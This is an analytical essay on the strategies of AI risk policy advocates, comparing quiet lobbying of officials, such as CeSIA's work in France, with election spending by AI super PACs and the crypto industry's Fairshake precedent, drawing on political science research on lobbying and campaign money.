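# What the histories of single-issue advocacy predict about insider strategies for AI risk policy

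## What insider strategies are and how AI risk advocates came to use them

Single-issue advocacy is an organised effort to change policy on one question by people who judge politicians only by their position on it. The American campaigns for Prohibition and for gun rights are the classic examples. Since 2023, a small group of organisations has worked in a similar way on the severe risks of artificial intelligence, chiefly that people could use advanced AI systems for large-scale attacks and that humans could lose control of the systems. Most of these organisations want governments to test the strongest models and make developers disclose dangers. Some want governments to stop developers from building stronger models.

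Advocates can try to influence decision-makers directly, which political scientists call an insider strategy, or through the public they answer to, which is called an outsider strategy. *Challenging the insider outsider approach to advocacy* (Wagner, Ocelík and colleagues, 2023) lists lobbying, policy forums and expert advice as insider strategies, and media campaigns, petitions and demonstrations as outsider ones. The usual assumption is that an organisation's resources determine which it uses. On this view, companies and scientific bodies use insider strategies because they have access (a regular opportunity to be heard by decision-makers), while movements without access protest publicly.

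Wagner and colleagues, however, found that in climate policy in Czechia, Finland, Ireland and Sweden, what an organisation's collaborators and like-minded peers were doing predicted its strategy better than what kind of organisation it was. Environmental groups both marched and lobbied, and fossil fuel companies ran media campaigns alongside their lobbying. Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin had already warned in *Interest Groups and Public Policy* (1994) against confusing a group's strategy with its status, since a group can send ministers polite memos for years without gaining a hearing. Wyn Grant, reviewing the British debate in *Pressure Politics* (2004), thought the distinction between insiders and outsiders still had some validity, partly because traditional insiders kept their advantages.

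For AI policy, the definition of an insider strategy has to be somewhat broader than lobbying. An insider strategy seeks policy change through officials, legislators, donors and campaign professionals rather than through mass participation. An outsider strategy relies on public persuasion, membership, protest and the press. Election spending is harder to classify because it pays for ads aimed at the public. It fits the insider category better, since a few donors and consultants decide which candidates to support, what the ads say and how much to spend, and the voters who see the ads don't join an organization or campaign.

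### Access, donors and elections

AI risk advocates first sought influence through direct access to policymakers. ControlAI (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), reported in March 2026 that it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. It also drafted a British bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Bills from individual members very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, prefers to work with ministerial staff and international bodies rather than parliaments. Its co-founder Charbel-Raphaël Segerie writes in *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026) that private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker, make up about 70% of its work. Neither group's figures measure how much its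 work affected policy.

Donors fund the staff who do the briefing, and so have a large say in which organisations exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation is a Washington advocacy group that former congressman Brad Carson and entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded in late 2023. It names the Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving and a handful of individuals among its supporters, and says it takes no money from for-profit corporations.

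Election spending mostly runs through super PACs, US committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. A group practises pressure politics when it uses such money to reward or punish politicians of any party for their stand on one issue. In June 2026, two rival networks did this in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

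Leading the Future, whose largest donors include the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes preemption unless adequate federal rules come with it. Its central organisation is Public First Action, a nonprofit that Carson founded with the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) lists three committees around the nonprofit, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. Public First Action's best-known donor is Anthropic, an AI company and a competitor of OpenAI. Both networks therefore receive money from AI companies or people close to them. Public First Action has accepted $20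 million in corporate donations, although Carson also helped found an advocacy group that refuses them.

PauseAI is an outsider group that recruits members and holds protests. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023 to seek a halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems. Its protests have often been very small. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the head of PauseAI's US branch has explained this by saying that people who understand the issue tend not to like protesting.

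### From briefings to super PACs

The first well-known act of AI risk advocacy was public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training the strongest systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the laboratories did not pause.

Private conversations achieved more that year. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, credits repeated meetings between prominent safety advocates and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, with producing an international AI Safety Summit and a state institute for testing AI models. In his account, politicians in 2023 knew that they did not understand AI, and the few people who could explain it to them were free to add warnings and policy proposals. The advocates were also suited to this work. Many came from effective altruism, a movement that tries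 to find the most effective ways of doing good, and Leicht argues that it had chosen early on to address elites rather than the general public.

The dates fit his account. In November 2023 the UK government made an existing taskforce permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The US Department of Commerce (2023) announced an American counterpart to coincide with the summit, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI that his successor later revoked. Official announcements can't establish who persuaded whom, though. Segerie thinks private work mattered a great deal, but he concedes that press coverage of AI risk often made it easier to gain access.

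By 2024 the advocates were no longer the only ones lobbying Congress about AI risk. IBM, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz were telling Congress that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Representative Ted Lieu, who had called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI a year earlier, now said he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to stop. The larger fight was over California's Senate Bill 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and allowed the state's attorney general to sue over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Leicht observes that after the fight any legislator's aide could look up which side an expert had taken, so a briefing from that expert no longer passed for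 neutral information.

In 2025 the main American gains came from the states. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the second Trump administration renamed the federal institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June and turned it towards AI's commercial potential, but kept some of its safety testing. In July the Senate voted down a freeze on state AI laws. California then enacted Senate Bill 53, another bill by Wiener, in September, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December. Both laws make large developers publish information about their safeguards and report serious safety incidents, much less than Senate Bill 1047 would have required. Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that will require the largest developers to commission independent audits from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier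 AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Election money arrived while the states were legislating. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million to support friendly politicians of both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back (Fortune, 2025). Carson and Stewart set up Public First Action soon afterwards. Anthropic announced its $20 million for the group in February 2026, and by the end of June Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to an article that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) posted. The groups reported these totals themselves, and outside counts sometimes differ. NPR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) put Leading the Future's total at a little over $75 million in July 2026. In Stan's account, AI super PACs had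 spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats by November, and most of the Republicans whom either side backed in the closest races had lost.

### How to tell whether a strategy worked

An insider strategy is better judged by what remains of its gains some years later, and by what advocates gave up to win them, than by the announcements it produces. The events of 2023 show why counting announcements as victories is a mistake.

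A durable win is a policy that officials still enforce years later, after power has moved to people who did not pass it. Enforcement here includes inspecting, publishing and fining. By this measure the British institute has done fairly well, since it outlived Sunak's government and continues as the AI Security Institute. The American one survived with a new name and a changed mission, which makes it a partial case at best. It is too early to judge the state laws, and the audit duty in Illinois has not yet begun.

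Backlash is organised opposition provoked by a policy or by the way advocates won it. Opposition that already existed does not count. Evidence of backlash includes new organisations, repeal bills, ballot measures or campaign money from people who give the policy or its backers as their reason. Leading the Future's attack on Bores nearly qualifies because its advertising named the RAISE Act, but investors in AI companies would have had a motive to seek lighter rules anyway. The same test applies to backlash against the other side. Axios reported that Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days in June 2026 and attributed the surge to anger at its rivals' spending. A fundraiser's explanation of its own success needs independent support, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) provides some. It described AI super PACs changing their tactics in October because of hostility from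 both parties.

Partisan capture happens when a cause depends on one party and so loses the other party's support and its bargaining power with the party it depends on. The clearest sign is roll-call votes that split along party lines. Another is a friendly party that takes the cause's supporters for granted and makes no effort to pass its laws. A party has little reason to work for a cause with low salience, meaning one that matters little to voters when they choose whom to vote for, even if the cause polls well. Leicht thought that in the first months of the second Trump administration AI safety was already "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", even though no notable Democrat had campaigned on it. Both super PAC networks keep a separate arm for each party, which shows that they intend to avoid capture, but only votes in Congress and the state legislatures can show whether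 they have succeeded.

Loss of legitimacy is the hardest outcome to observe. A group has legitimacy when even its opponents accept that it has a rightful claim to influence a decision. When a group loses it, officials may stop meeting with the group, candidates may return its money or campaign against it, and reporters may write about its funders instead of its proposals. Attacks from declared opponents are weak evidence, because opponents attack a group whether or not it has lost legitimacy. Bores, for example, called the donors behind Leading the Future oligarchs just after they had spent millions to beat him. Criticism from people with no stake in a group's defeat is stronger evidence. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* objected that Public First Action, which campaigns for openness from AI companies, had passed at least $5.5 million from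 anonymous donors to super PACs. A single article like this, about either group, is a warning sign but doesn't show that the group has lost legitimacy.

### Three views of where to go next

Advocates disagree about what to conclude from this. Segerie argues for working quietly with officials, because in many governments a handful of people make the important decisions, and they listen to advisers who have been useful to them before. Carson argues for spending on elections, because a legislator who expects several million dollars of hostile advertising needs to know that help will come. Public First Action promises that "no elected official will stand alone" in backing safeguards. A third view is that public support has to come first. The research group Social Change Lab, whose report Transformer quotes, argues that social movements could be critical in pressing companies and policymakers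 to be cautious, though one of its researchers also recommends a diversity of tactics. PauseAI US believes that a pause is already popular with Americans and sees its job as turning that popularity into action.

Much of the disagreement is about whether wins last. Segerie accepts that access to an executive depends on who is in the cabinet and will probably vanish at an election, while he considers legislatures and public pressure slower but more durable. A wide public movement, however, may find it harder to keep the support of both parties. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which is trying to build such a movement, cites climate change becoming a partisan issue in the United States as the outcome to avoid "at all costs".

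A few large donors can build an organisation in months, but their money can damage its standing as a voice for the public. Advice also differs on when to accept a deal. Segerie complains that outsiders who hold out for a moratorium neglect modest requests, such as mandatory incident reporting, that could pass now. Leicht advises against some easy victories because he thinks they can leave the cause with unpopular laws and unwelcome allies.

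The newest question is whether election money leads politicians to defer to the donors or resist them. Molly White, a researcher who tracks the technology industry's political spending, told NPR that a major aim of the super PACs in the Bores race was to send a message to other candidates, and that the winning side would use its victories as a threat. Bores lost, but the advertising seems mainly to have made him better known, and Micah Lasher, who beat him, had co-sponsored the same AI law without drawing the same attack.

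## The case for working quietly with officials

Segerie's case for private work draws mainly on France, whose system he knows well. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, he writes that the president's office sets the long-term direction, while the prime minister's office and a few ministries decide what the national AI safety institute does and what France asks for at the G7. He would rather talk to the two or three people in the executive who matter to his work than try to win over parliament, because he thinks a well-briefed cabinet adviser is "worth a lot more" than an equally well-briefed MP picked at random.

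Segerie doesn't recommend this everywhere. British prime ministers come from Parliament and depend on its support, so he thinks ControlAI's briefings of MPs make sense there. French AI law, however, mostly follows the European Union's AI Act, so the French parliament has less to decide. International bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, don't answer to any parliament. Laws also need officials to carry them out. Segerie thinks the AI Act will succeed only if the European Commission's AI Office does its job and a commissioner is willing to fine companies. The act doesn't cover military uses, so only the executive can deal with those.

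### From the bazooka to the trusted adviser

Segerie describes three ways to behave in a meeting. In the one he calls the bazooka, the advocate delivers prepared talking points regardless of what the official needs. Segerie worked this way when he started. It can succeed with legislators, because there are hundreds of them and one bad meeting does little harm. In a ministry, where three or four people may matter and all of them know each other, it can ruin a relationship the advocate cannot replace.

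The advocate acts as a useful assistant, finding out what the official is working on that month and helping with it, even if the subject has little to do with catastrophic risk. The help might be a short note, an introduction, or the news that another official document already uses a certain phrase, so the official can repeat it without political risk. Weeks or months later, the official calls with a question closer to the advocate's real concern. The advocate is now a trusted adviser and can talk about severe risks to someone who is ready to listen. Segerie insists that this conversation has to happen eventually, since an advocate who never says what he believes risks "becoming a sycophant".

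To show how much happens in private, Segerie lists decisions whose history few people know. Someone convinced Sunak about AI risk, someone shaped the British institute, and someone got rules for general-purpose AI models into the AI Act. The act's Code of Practice tells developers of those models how they can comply. According to Segerie, the AI Office at first planned to draft the code with industry alone, until someone got civil society included. Because readers could take the list as a claim of credit, he added a note that CeSIA "was not in the vast majority of those rooms".

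He makes more specific claims about two smaller cases. CeSIA worked on the questionnaire for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme in which AI companies publicly answer questions about how they manage risks. He writes that CeSIA made sure the questions covered whistleblower protection and the point at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable. At UNESCO, a working group's draft report on red lines for AI covered how people use AI but not how AI systems themselves behave, and CeSIA wrote the missing section.

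An official who was present could confirm or deny either story. An outsider can't tell whether similar text would have appeared anyway, and Segerie's list shows only that somebody made the larger decisions in private. A group that spent a year writing memos nobody read would have the same public record as one whose memos changed a government's position. Segerie warns donors that they probably underfund work they cannot see. He may be right, but the same secrecy makes it hard for donors to notice when such work fails.

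One of Segerie's main measures of his work is how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite language they already find acceptable, so a high count may mean the officials have shaped the advocate. Segerie says he takes this seriously. The objection is hard for an insider to answer, because his citations would also go up if he had slowly stopped asking for anything difficult.

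### Why officials accept the help

Political scientists have an explanation for why this sort of help gets a hearing, although they developed it for legislatures. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) begins with a puzzle. Researchers since the 1960s had found that lobbyists spent most of their time with legislators who already agreed with them, but lobbyists who were buying votes or changing minds would concentrate on undecided legislators. Legislators also regularly listened to think tanks and public interest groups that had no campaign money to offer and no large membership to mobilise.

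Hall and Deardorff concluded that lobbying usually works as a subsidy. Legislators care about many issues and have too little time and staff to work on them all. Lobbyists follow only a few, so they can supply analysis, draft speeches and amendments, and report how colleagues are likely to vote. They offer this help to legislators who want the same outcome, who then do more to achieve it.

The model comes from the economics of household spending. A legislator has a fixed budget of effort and divides it between the lobbyist's issue and everything else, according to how much she values progress on each. Suppose her office gives a fifth of its time to AI, and a lobbyist hands over a finished speech that saves ten hours of work. The office's priorities haven't changed, so it will spend about two of those hours on AI and eight on other matters. Hall and Deardorff call this kind of help a simple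 grant.

They think most lobbying is better described as a matching grant. The lobbyist offers, for example, to develop an amendment with the legislator's aide, and the more time the aide puts in, the more help the office receives. An hour spent on AI then achieves more, so the office has a reason to shift time to it from other subjects.

This account predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most and, among equally keen allies, will prefer those with the most power to advance a bill, such as committee chairs. They will ignore opponents and spend little time on the uncommitted. Groups with nothing to offer at election time should still get access to legislators who share their aims, which is encouraging for small AI nonprofits whose main asset is technical knowledge.

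The theory supports only part of Segerie's case. It explains why a busy official would take a call from an organisation with no money or voters behind it. But when the organisation helps with a subject other than AI risk, the help is a simple grant, and the official will spend most of the time it saves on existing priorities. The theory also doesn't predict that free help will turn an indifferent official into an ally. Segerie believes that officials who trust an advocate will eventually listen to an unwelcome message. That would be persuasion, which Hall and Deardorff accept as real but consider relatively uncommon, and Segerie's main evidence for it is his own experience.

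### How often lobbying succeeds

To study ordinary lobbying as well as the famous cases, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues asked Washington lobbyists to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This gave them the 98 issues in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2008), which ranged from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for four years. After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the issues. After four years, it had not changed on 58, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27.

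The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI), a think tank, interpreted these results more optimistically. It observed that the chance of change grew with time and suggested that a longer study might have found change on more than half the issues. That is plausible, since lobbying on 62 of the 98 issues had begun before the study's first two years and continued after them. But neither interpretation shows how often lobbyists succeed, because many of them were trying to prevent change and some of the changes would have come without lobbying.

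Money did little to predict which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52% of the issues where the researchers could compare the two sides, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions got its way on 47%. Well-funded groups often faced well-funded opponents, and most coalitions included both rich and poor members.

The White House made a larger difference. In Baumgartner and colleagues' statistical model, defenders of an existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was. Challengers had a 24% chance of winning at least a modest change when the administration stayed out of the way or helped them, and a 6% chance when it defended existing policy. Presidents presumably choose some fights because they expect to win them, so these gaps overstate the White House's effect. Other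 powerful allies did not help in the same way. The side with more high-level allies, who could include party leaders in Congress as well as the White House, won on only 45% of the issues where either side had any.

A friendly president can help a cause with few resources get its policy adopted, as one of the 98 issues shows. ACT UP, an AIDS protest group with no lobbyists, joined other citizen groups in asking for cheap generic AIDS drugs in Africa, which the large drug companies opposed. After Congress dropped the measure from a trade bill, President Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

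All this supports Segerie's focus on the executive, as does the finding that about 40% of the advocates in the study were government officials. It is less encouraging for Americans who want federal limits on AI companies. *You (Probably) Don’t Know How Pressure Politics Work*, a 2026 essay on AI lobbying, predicts that the White House will keep endorsing light regulation until 2028. That would leave safety advocates among the challengers with a 6% chance, unless they can change the administration's mind.

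The kind of issue also matters. Mahoney (2007), in *Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union*, interviewed 149 advocates in Washington and Brussels about 47 issues, and found that differences between issues explained success much better than differences between the two political systems. *Pressure Politics Work*, as the AI lobbying essay may be called for short, reports her American success rates:

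| Type of issue or goal | Result reported by US lobbyists |
|---|---|
| Niche issue | 60% fully reached their goal |
| Issue affecting a large sector | 33% fully reached their goal |
| Issue affecting the whole system | 7% fully reached their goal |
| No press stories | 40% fully reached their goal |
| More than 50 press stories | None fully reached their goal |
| Defending existing policy | 81% had at least some success |
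| Seeking change | 41% had at least some success |

The American figures come from only 65 cases, so some of these percentages must be based on just a few lobbyists. Other research more weakly supports the idea that quiet issues are easier. Lerner (2020), in *Informational Lobbying*, reviewed the American evidence and was 85% confident that talking directly to policymakers can change policy, but only 65% confident that it works better when the public isn't paying attention. He also thought the evidence was considerably worse than in other areas of social science.

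The results for the 98 issues, if anything, suggest the opposite. Policy changed within four years on 19 of the 34 issues that received the most attention and on 9 of the 29 that received the least, although the relationship between attention and change was not statistically significant. Mahoney recorded whether advocates got what they wanted, while Baumgartner and colleagues recorded whether policy changed. Publicity may make change more likely but leave each group with less say over its content.

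Segerie's clearest successes, a few questions on a form and a section of a report, are the sort of narrow request that lobbyists in Mahoney's study usually won. But binding rules for the largest AI developers would affect a whole industry, and they already have organised opponents and heavy press coverage. Leicht reached a similar conclusion about what he and others call Secret Congress, the bipartisan lawmaking that happens with little public attention. He argues that it works for cheap policies, but that one party will see an advantage in publicising a costly one. He adds that many politicians now overestimate their understanding of AI, which makes them harder to brief.

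### When the officials leave

An adviser can lose influence when the official who trusts him leaves office. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that the revenue generated by lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator fell by 24% when the senator left office. The fall was immediate and lasting, and was larger for more senior senators. The lobbyists still knew as much about policy as before, so clients had evidently been paying in part for the connection.

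They also kept about three-quarters of their revenue, which suggests that clients were paying mostly for expertise and other contacts. A small AI organisation that depends on a few advisers in one cabinet would have less to fall back on. However, revenue measures what clients will pay, and is weak evidence of how much a lobbyist changes policy.

Policies made by the executive are exposed to the same risk. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers of the most powerful AI models report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Neither action needed a vote in Congress. Leicht, writing in the months after the revocation, saw few Democratic efforts to protect Biden's AI orders or the testing institute, and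 little sign that the party would make AI safety a priority in later elections.

Parts of Biden's policy survived. The testing institute continued under its new name. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget replaced Biden's guidance on how federal agencies use AI, but the new version still required agencies to have chief AI officers and to take precautions with high-impact uses. These arrangements suited an administration that wanted the government to adopt AI. The duty to report safety tests, which mattered more to people worried about severe risks, ended with the order.

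A statute is harder to remove, because repeal has to pass both chambers of Congress and normally needs the president's signature. The obstacles that kept policy unchanged on 58 of the 98 issues would also protect an AI law once it passed. Leicht makes the same point about laws in general, except those on extremely politicised subjects.

The histories that Baumgartner and colleagues collected include several executive decisions that were followed by a change of president. In 1997 Clinton's Interior Department ruled that mining companies could have only one processing site per claim. The industry asked Congress to overturn the ruling, but by the end of 1999 it had won only an exemption for one mine. After George W. Bush took office in 2001, his appointees simply rescinded the ruling. Bush also partly reversed a Clinton policy on building roads in national forests.

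But a rule from the end of Clinton's presidency that cut the sulphur in petrol survived, and the Bush administration later extended it to diesel. Carmakers and environmentalists had both supported the rule, and oil refiners had trouble disputing the evidence for it. Statutes also varied in how settled they were. Nobody tried to repeal a law on needle injuries in hospitals that Congress had passed without an opposing vote, but lobbyists kept fighting over the estate tax after Congress had voted to phase it out. These cases are too few to give survival rates for orders and statutes, but they suggest that an executive policy is more likely to last if part of the affected industry wants to keep it.

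Segerie acknowledges the danger but recommends that more people concerned about AI take jobs inside government, and he names ML4Good, Horizon and Talos as programmes that have placed people in relevant institutions. A civil servant may still be in post after a minister has left. If CeSIA had three times the staff, he would devote a third of its effort to parliamentarians. American opposition has held up work in several international forums, and he thinks people who can get access to the White House should make doing so a priority. He concedes that much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait if the American government refuses to engage until 2028.

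An earlier draft of Segerie's essay said that the general public has no power, but he has since changed his mind. He writes that child safety dominates the AI agenda in several countries mostly because voters care about it. CeSIA's own poll found that French supporters of red lines for AI outnumbered opponents by nine to one, across party lines. Segerie uses this result in private meetings to assure political advisers that they can back such limits without political risk.

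## The case for spending on elections

A legislator who ignores a good memo on AI risk faces no consequences for it at the next election. Supporters of election spending want to change that, and they point out that the other side is already spending. Leading the Future had put more than $24 million into primaries by the end of June 2026, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

The blogger Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, urged people worried about AI to spend money on elections too. He argued that American politics is cheap. All the candidates, parties and outside groups in the 2018 elections together spent about $5 billion, less than half of what Americans spent on almonds that year. One or two determined billionaires can therefore distort national politics, but a committed group of ordinary professionals can also afford to resist them. Candidates prefer direct donations,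 which the law caps at about $7,000 per donor, to advertising by a super PAC they don't control. A thousand donors giving the maximum would supply $7 million, which Alexander thought was about as much as anyone can raise in direct donations.

### When politicians follow donors

Daniel Eth, who writes about AI policy, explained in a 2025 thread why such money might work even when voters disagree with the donors. Suppose most people in a district want the government to regulate AI but almost none would change their vote over it, while a few donors oppose regulation strongly enough to spend millions on the issue. A legislator who sides with the voters gains almost nothing, because those voters will choose based on inflation or health care. One who sides with the donors gets advertising that wins at least some votes. On abortion or immigration, where many people would switch their vote, a legislator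 does better to follow the voters.

On this reasoning, the advertisements don't need to mention AI, and shouldn't if the donors' position is unpopular. They should carry whatever message most hurts an opponent or most helps an ally. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that AI super PACs in Texas have run ads of this sort.

Eth then argued that even if a few members of Congress defy the industry, they can't pass a bill if most of their colleagues are afraid to. Party leaders can stop almost any bill, and they want donors' money for the close races that decide who holds the majority.

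Readers of the thread asked why other industries don't spend $100 million if it buys so much. One also recalled research finding that campaign spending wins surprisingly few votes. Two others replied, though neither gave data. One said the people behind the crypto campaign, described below, must have been unusually good at politics. The other suspected that studies finding no effect had looked mainly at issues voters care about, where Eth's argument wouldn't apply.

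Eth's argument also depends on AI staying a low-salience issue, and observers disagreed about that in the same week of June 2026. Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Americans were starting to care intensely about AI, so the crypto method would fail. Fortune (2026) reported that voters weren't ready to care about AI.

### Fairshake in 2024

The method came from Fairshake, a network of three super PACs that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Andreessen Horowitz is a major funder of both Fairshake and Leading the Future. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, is also a Fairshake spokesman, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

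Fairshake's other main funders were Coinbase, which runs a cryptocurrency exchange, and the payments company Ripple. Coinbase gave $25 million days after President Biden vetoed a bill the industry wanted, following similar gifts from the other two main funders (Rowe 2024, *Coinbase donates $25 million to super PAC Fairshake*). The donors had a lot to lose from hostile regulators. Ripple alone faced nearly $2 billion in penalties, according to the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2024). Alexander put the network's total at $260 million, while the real estate group that is usually among the largest industry donors raised $20 million. By late October, Fairshake had spent $140 million and planned to spend more than $40 million in the final weeks (Bloomberg 2024, *Crypto’s Political Money Cannon Still Has Millions to Deploy*).

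Mueller (2025), in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, compared this spending with that of AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby group with a large super PAC of its own. The best-known races were these:

| Race | Fairshake network's spending | Result | Other things that may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Senate | $40.13 million to help Republican Bernie Moreno | Sherrod Brown (D) lost his seat | The state had been moving to the right |
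| California, Senate primary | About $10 million against Katie Porter (D) | Porter came third | AIPAC gave $5 million to a super PAC supporting the winner, Adam Schiff |
| Arizona and Michigan, Senate | About $20 million in total for two Democrats | Both won | Both states had expensive, closely fought campaigns |
| New York, House primary | $2.08 million against Jamaal Bowman (D) | Bowman lost | AIPAC's super PAC had started a month earlier and spent $9.87 million |
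| Missouri, House primary | $1.41 million against Cori Bush (D) | Bush lost | AIPAC's super PAC had started eight weeks earlier and spent $5.24 million |

Ohio is the seat the money is most likely to have decided. Brown chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was one of the industry's harshest critics. The Intercept (2024) reported in October that he had twice won against the state's rightward trend and was narrowly ahead. Tim Scott, the Republican who now chairs the committee, later told a crypto conference that the industry had "put Bernie Moreno in the Senate". That may be true, but Donald Trump was also on the ballot and won the presidency, so it is impossible to know whether Brown would have lost without the $40 million.

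In California, the ads accused Porter of mistreating her staff and didn't mention crypto. Alexander describes her as a critic of the industry, but Mueller reports that she had taken no real position on it. If Mueller is right, the attack was more alarming to other politicians because staying quiet about crypto hadn't protected her. Alexander concedes that she might have lost anyway. A former Coinbase employee, quoted in Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024), said that Fairshake had almost no interest in explaining crypto and aimed to hit politicians "where they are most sensitive—reelection".

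Most of Fairshake's victories were much easier. NBC Miami reported that it backed the winner in 33 of the first 35 primaries it entered. It backed 56 candidates in the general election, and the first 48 whose races were called all won. But Cryptonewz (2024) noted that Fairshake had mostly picked these candidates in primaries for safe districts, where the primary winner was likely to win in November too.

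Mueller found that 61 of the 65 races Fairshake entered had also drawn AIPAC money. A person who knew about Fairshake's internal discussions said that it joined many of them for publicity, "because they knew it might be a sure thing". Fairshake denied this, and some overlap was inevitable because AIPAC had endorsed 361 candidates. Either way, a win rate made up largely of safe seats is poor evidence of how many votes the ads moved. The wins still helped Fairshake, because politicians and reporters counted them.

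### The laws that followed

In July 2025 President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. It was the first major crypto law Congress had passed. The Senate passed it 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour (NOTUS's *The Senate Passes Its Landmark Cryptocurrency Bill*), and the House passed it 308 to 122, with 102 Democrats in favour (CBS News). The industry wanted the CLARITY Act even more, because it would settle which regulators oversee digital assets. The House passed that bill the same week with 78 Democratic votes (Crypto in America's *Crypto’s Biggest Week Ends With GENIUS Act Poised to Become Law*), but it then stalled in the Senate. When the Senate Banking Committee advanced it in May 2026, nine of the committee's eleven Democrats voted against it (Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026)).

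Much of this might have happened without Fairshake. An earlier version of the CLARITY Act, called FIT21, cleared two House committees in the summer of 2023 and passed the House in May 2024 with the votes of 71 Democrats (Roberts, 2024). Democratic support for this kind of bill grew by only seven votes between then and July 2025, although Fairshake did most of its spending in that period. Fortune (2024) gave much of the credit for FIT21 to Patrick McHenry, the Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, and noted that Democratic leaders chose not to press their members to vote no. However, Porter had lost before the FIT21 vote, so fear of Fairshake may have helped to produce the 71 Democratic votes.

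The election itself made a bigger difference. Trump had become a champion of crypto during the campaign, and his party won both chambers of Congress. Those victories would have put crypto bills on the agenda anyway. But only 50 Republican senators voted for the GENIUS Act, and ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes. If Fairshake decided whether the law passed, it most likely did so by making it easier for Senate Democrats to vote yes.

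There is some evidence that Fairshake's spending made other politicians friendlier to crypto. According to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, Angela Alsobrooks and David Trone had shown little interest in crypto during the 2024 Democratic Senate primary in Maryland. Both took up the subject when Fairshake signalled that it might spend against them as it had against Porter. Within days Alsobrooks had filled in an industry questionnaire and agreed with every talking point, and as a senator she cosponsored the GENIUS Act. Even Sherrod Brown has softened. When he ran for the Senate again in 2026, his campaign said he accepted crypto as part of the economy and would "keep an open mind".

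Gratitude for past help was less reliable. Ruben Gallego of Arizona had received $10 million in crypto super PAC support, but White, in *GENIUS Act stablecoin bill stalls in the Senate*, lists him and Alsobrooks among the Democrats who at one point voted to block the bill. Democratic opposition had grown after the Trump family's crypto business issued its own stablecoin. Once the bill became a question about the president, crypto money had less influence on his opponents.

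### What researchers have found about money and votes

Donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, so a politician who helps a donor might have done so without the donation. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem with an experiment. In the summer of 2013, a liberal group, CREDO Action, asked 191 House members of one party to meet its local supporters about a bill to ban a chemical. The supporters had all given money to political campaigns. A random third of the offices received an email that described the supporters as "active political donors", and the rest received the same email with "concerned constituents" instead.

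The member of Congress or the chief of staff agreed to attend the meeting in 12.5% of the offices that were told the attendees were donors, compared with 2.4% of the other offices. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although it rests on only about eight meetings against three. When any senior aide is also counted, the shares were 18.8% and 5.5%. Donors met with more senior people but did not get more meetings overall.

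The emails never said that the visitors had given to that member, so the prospect of future money, or of money for a rival, may have been enough to gain access. But the experiment measured access and couldn't show an effect on policy. Only nine members later cosponsored the bill, the same share in both groups, and Congress never voted on it.

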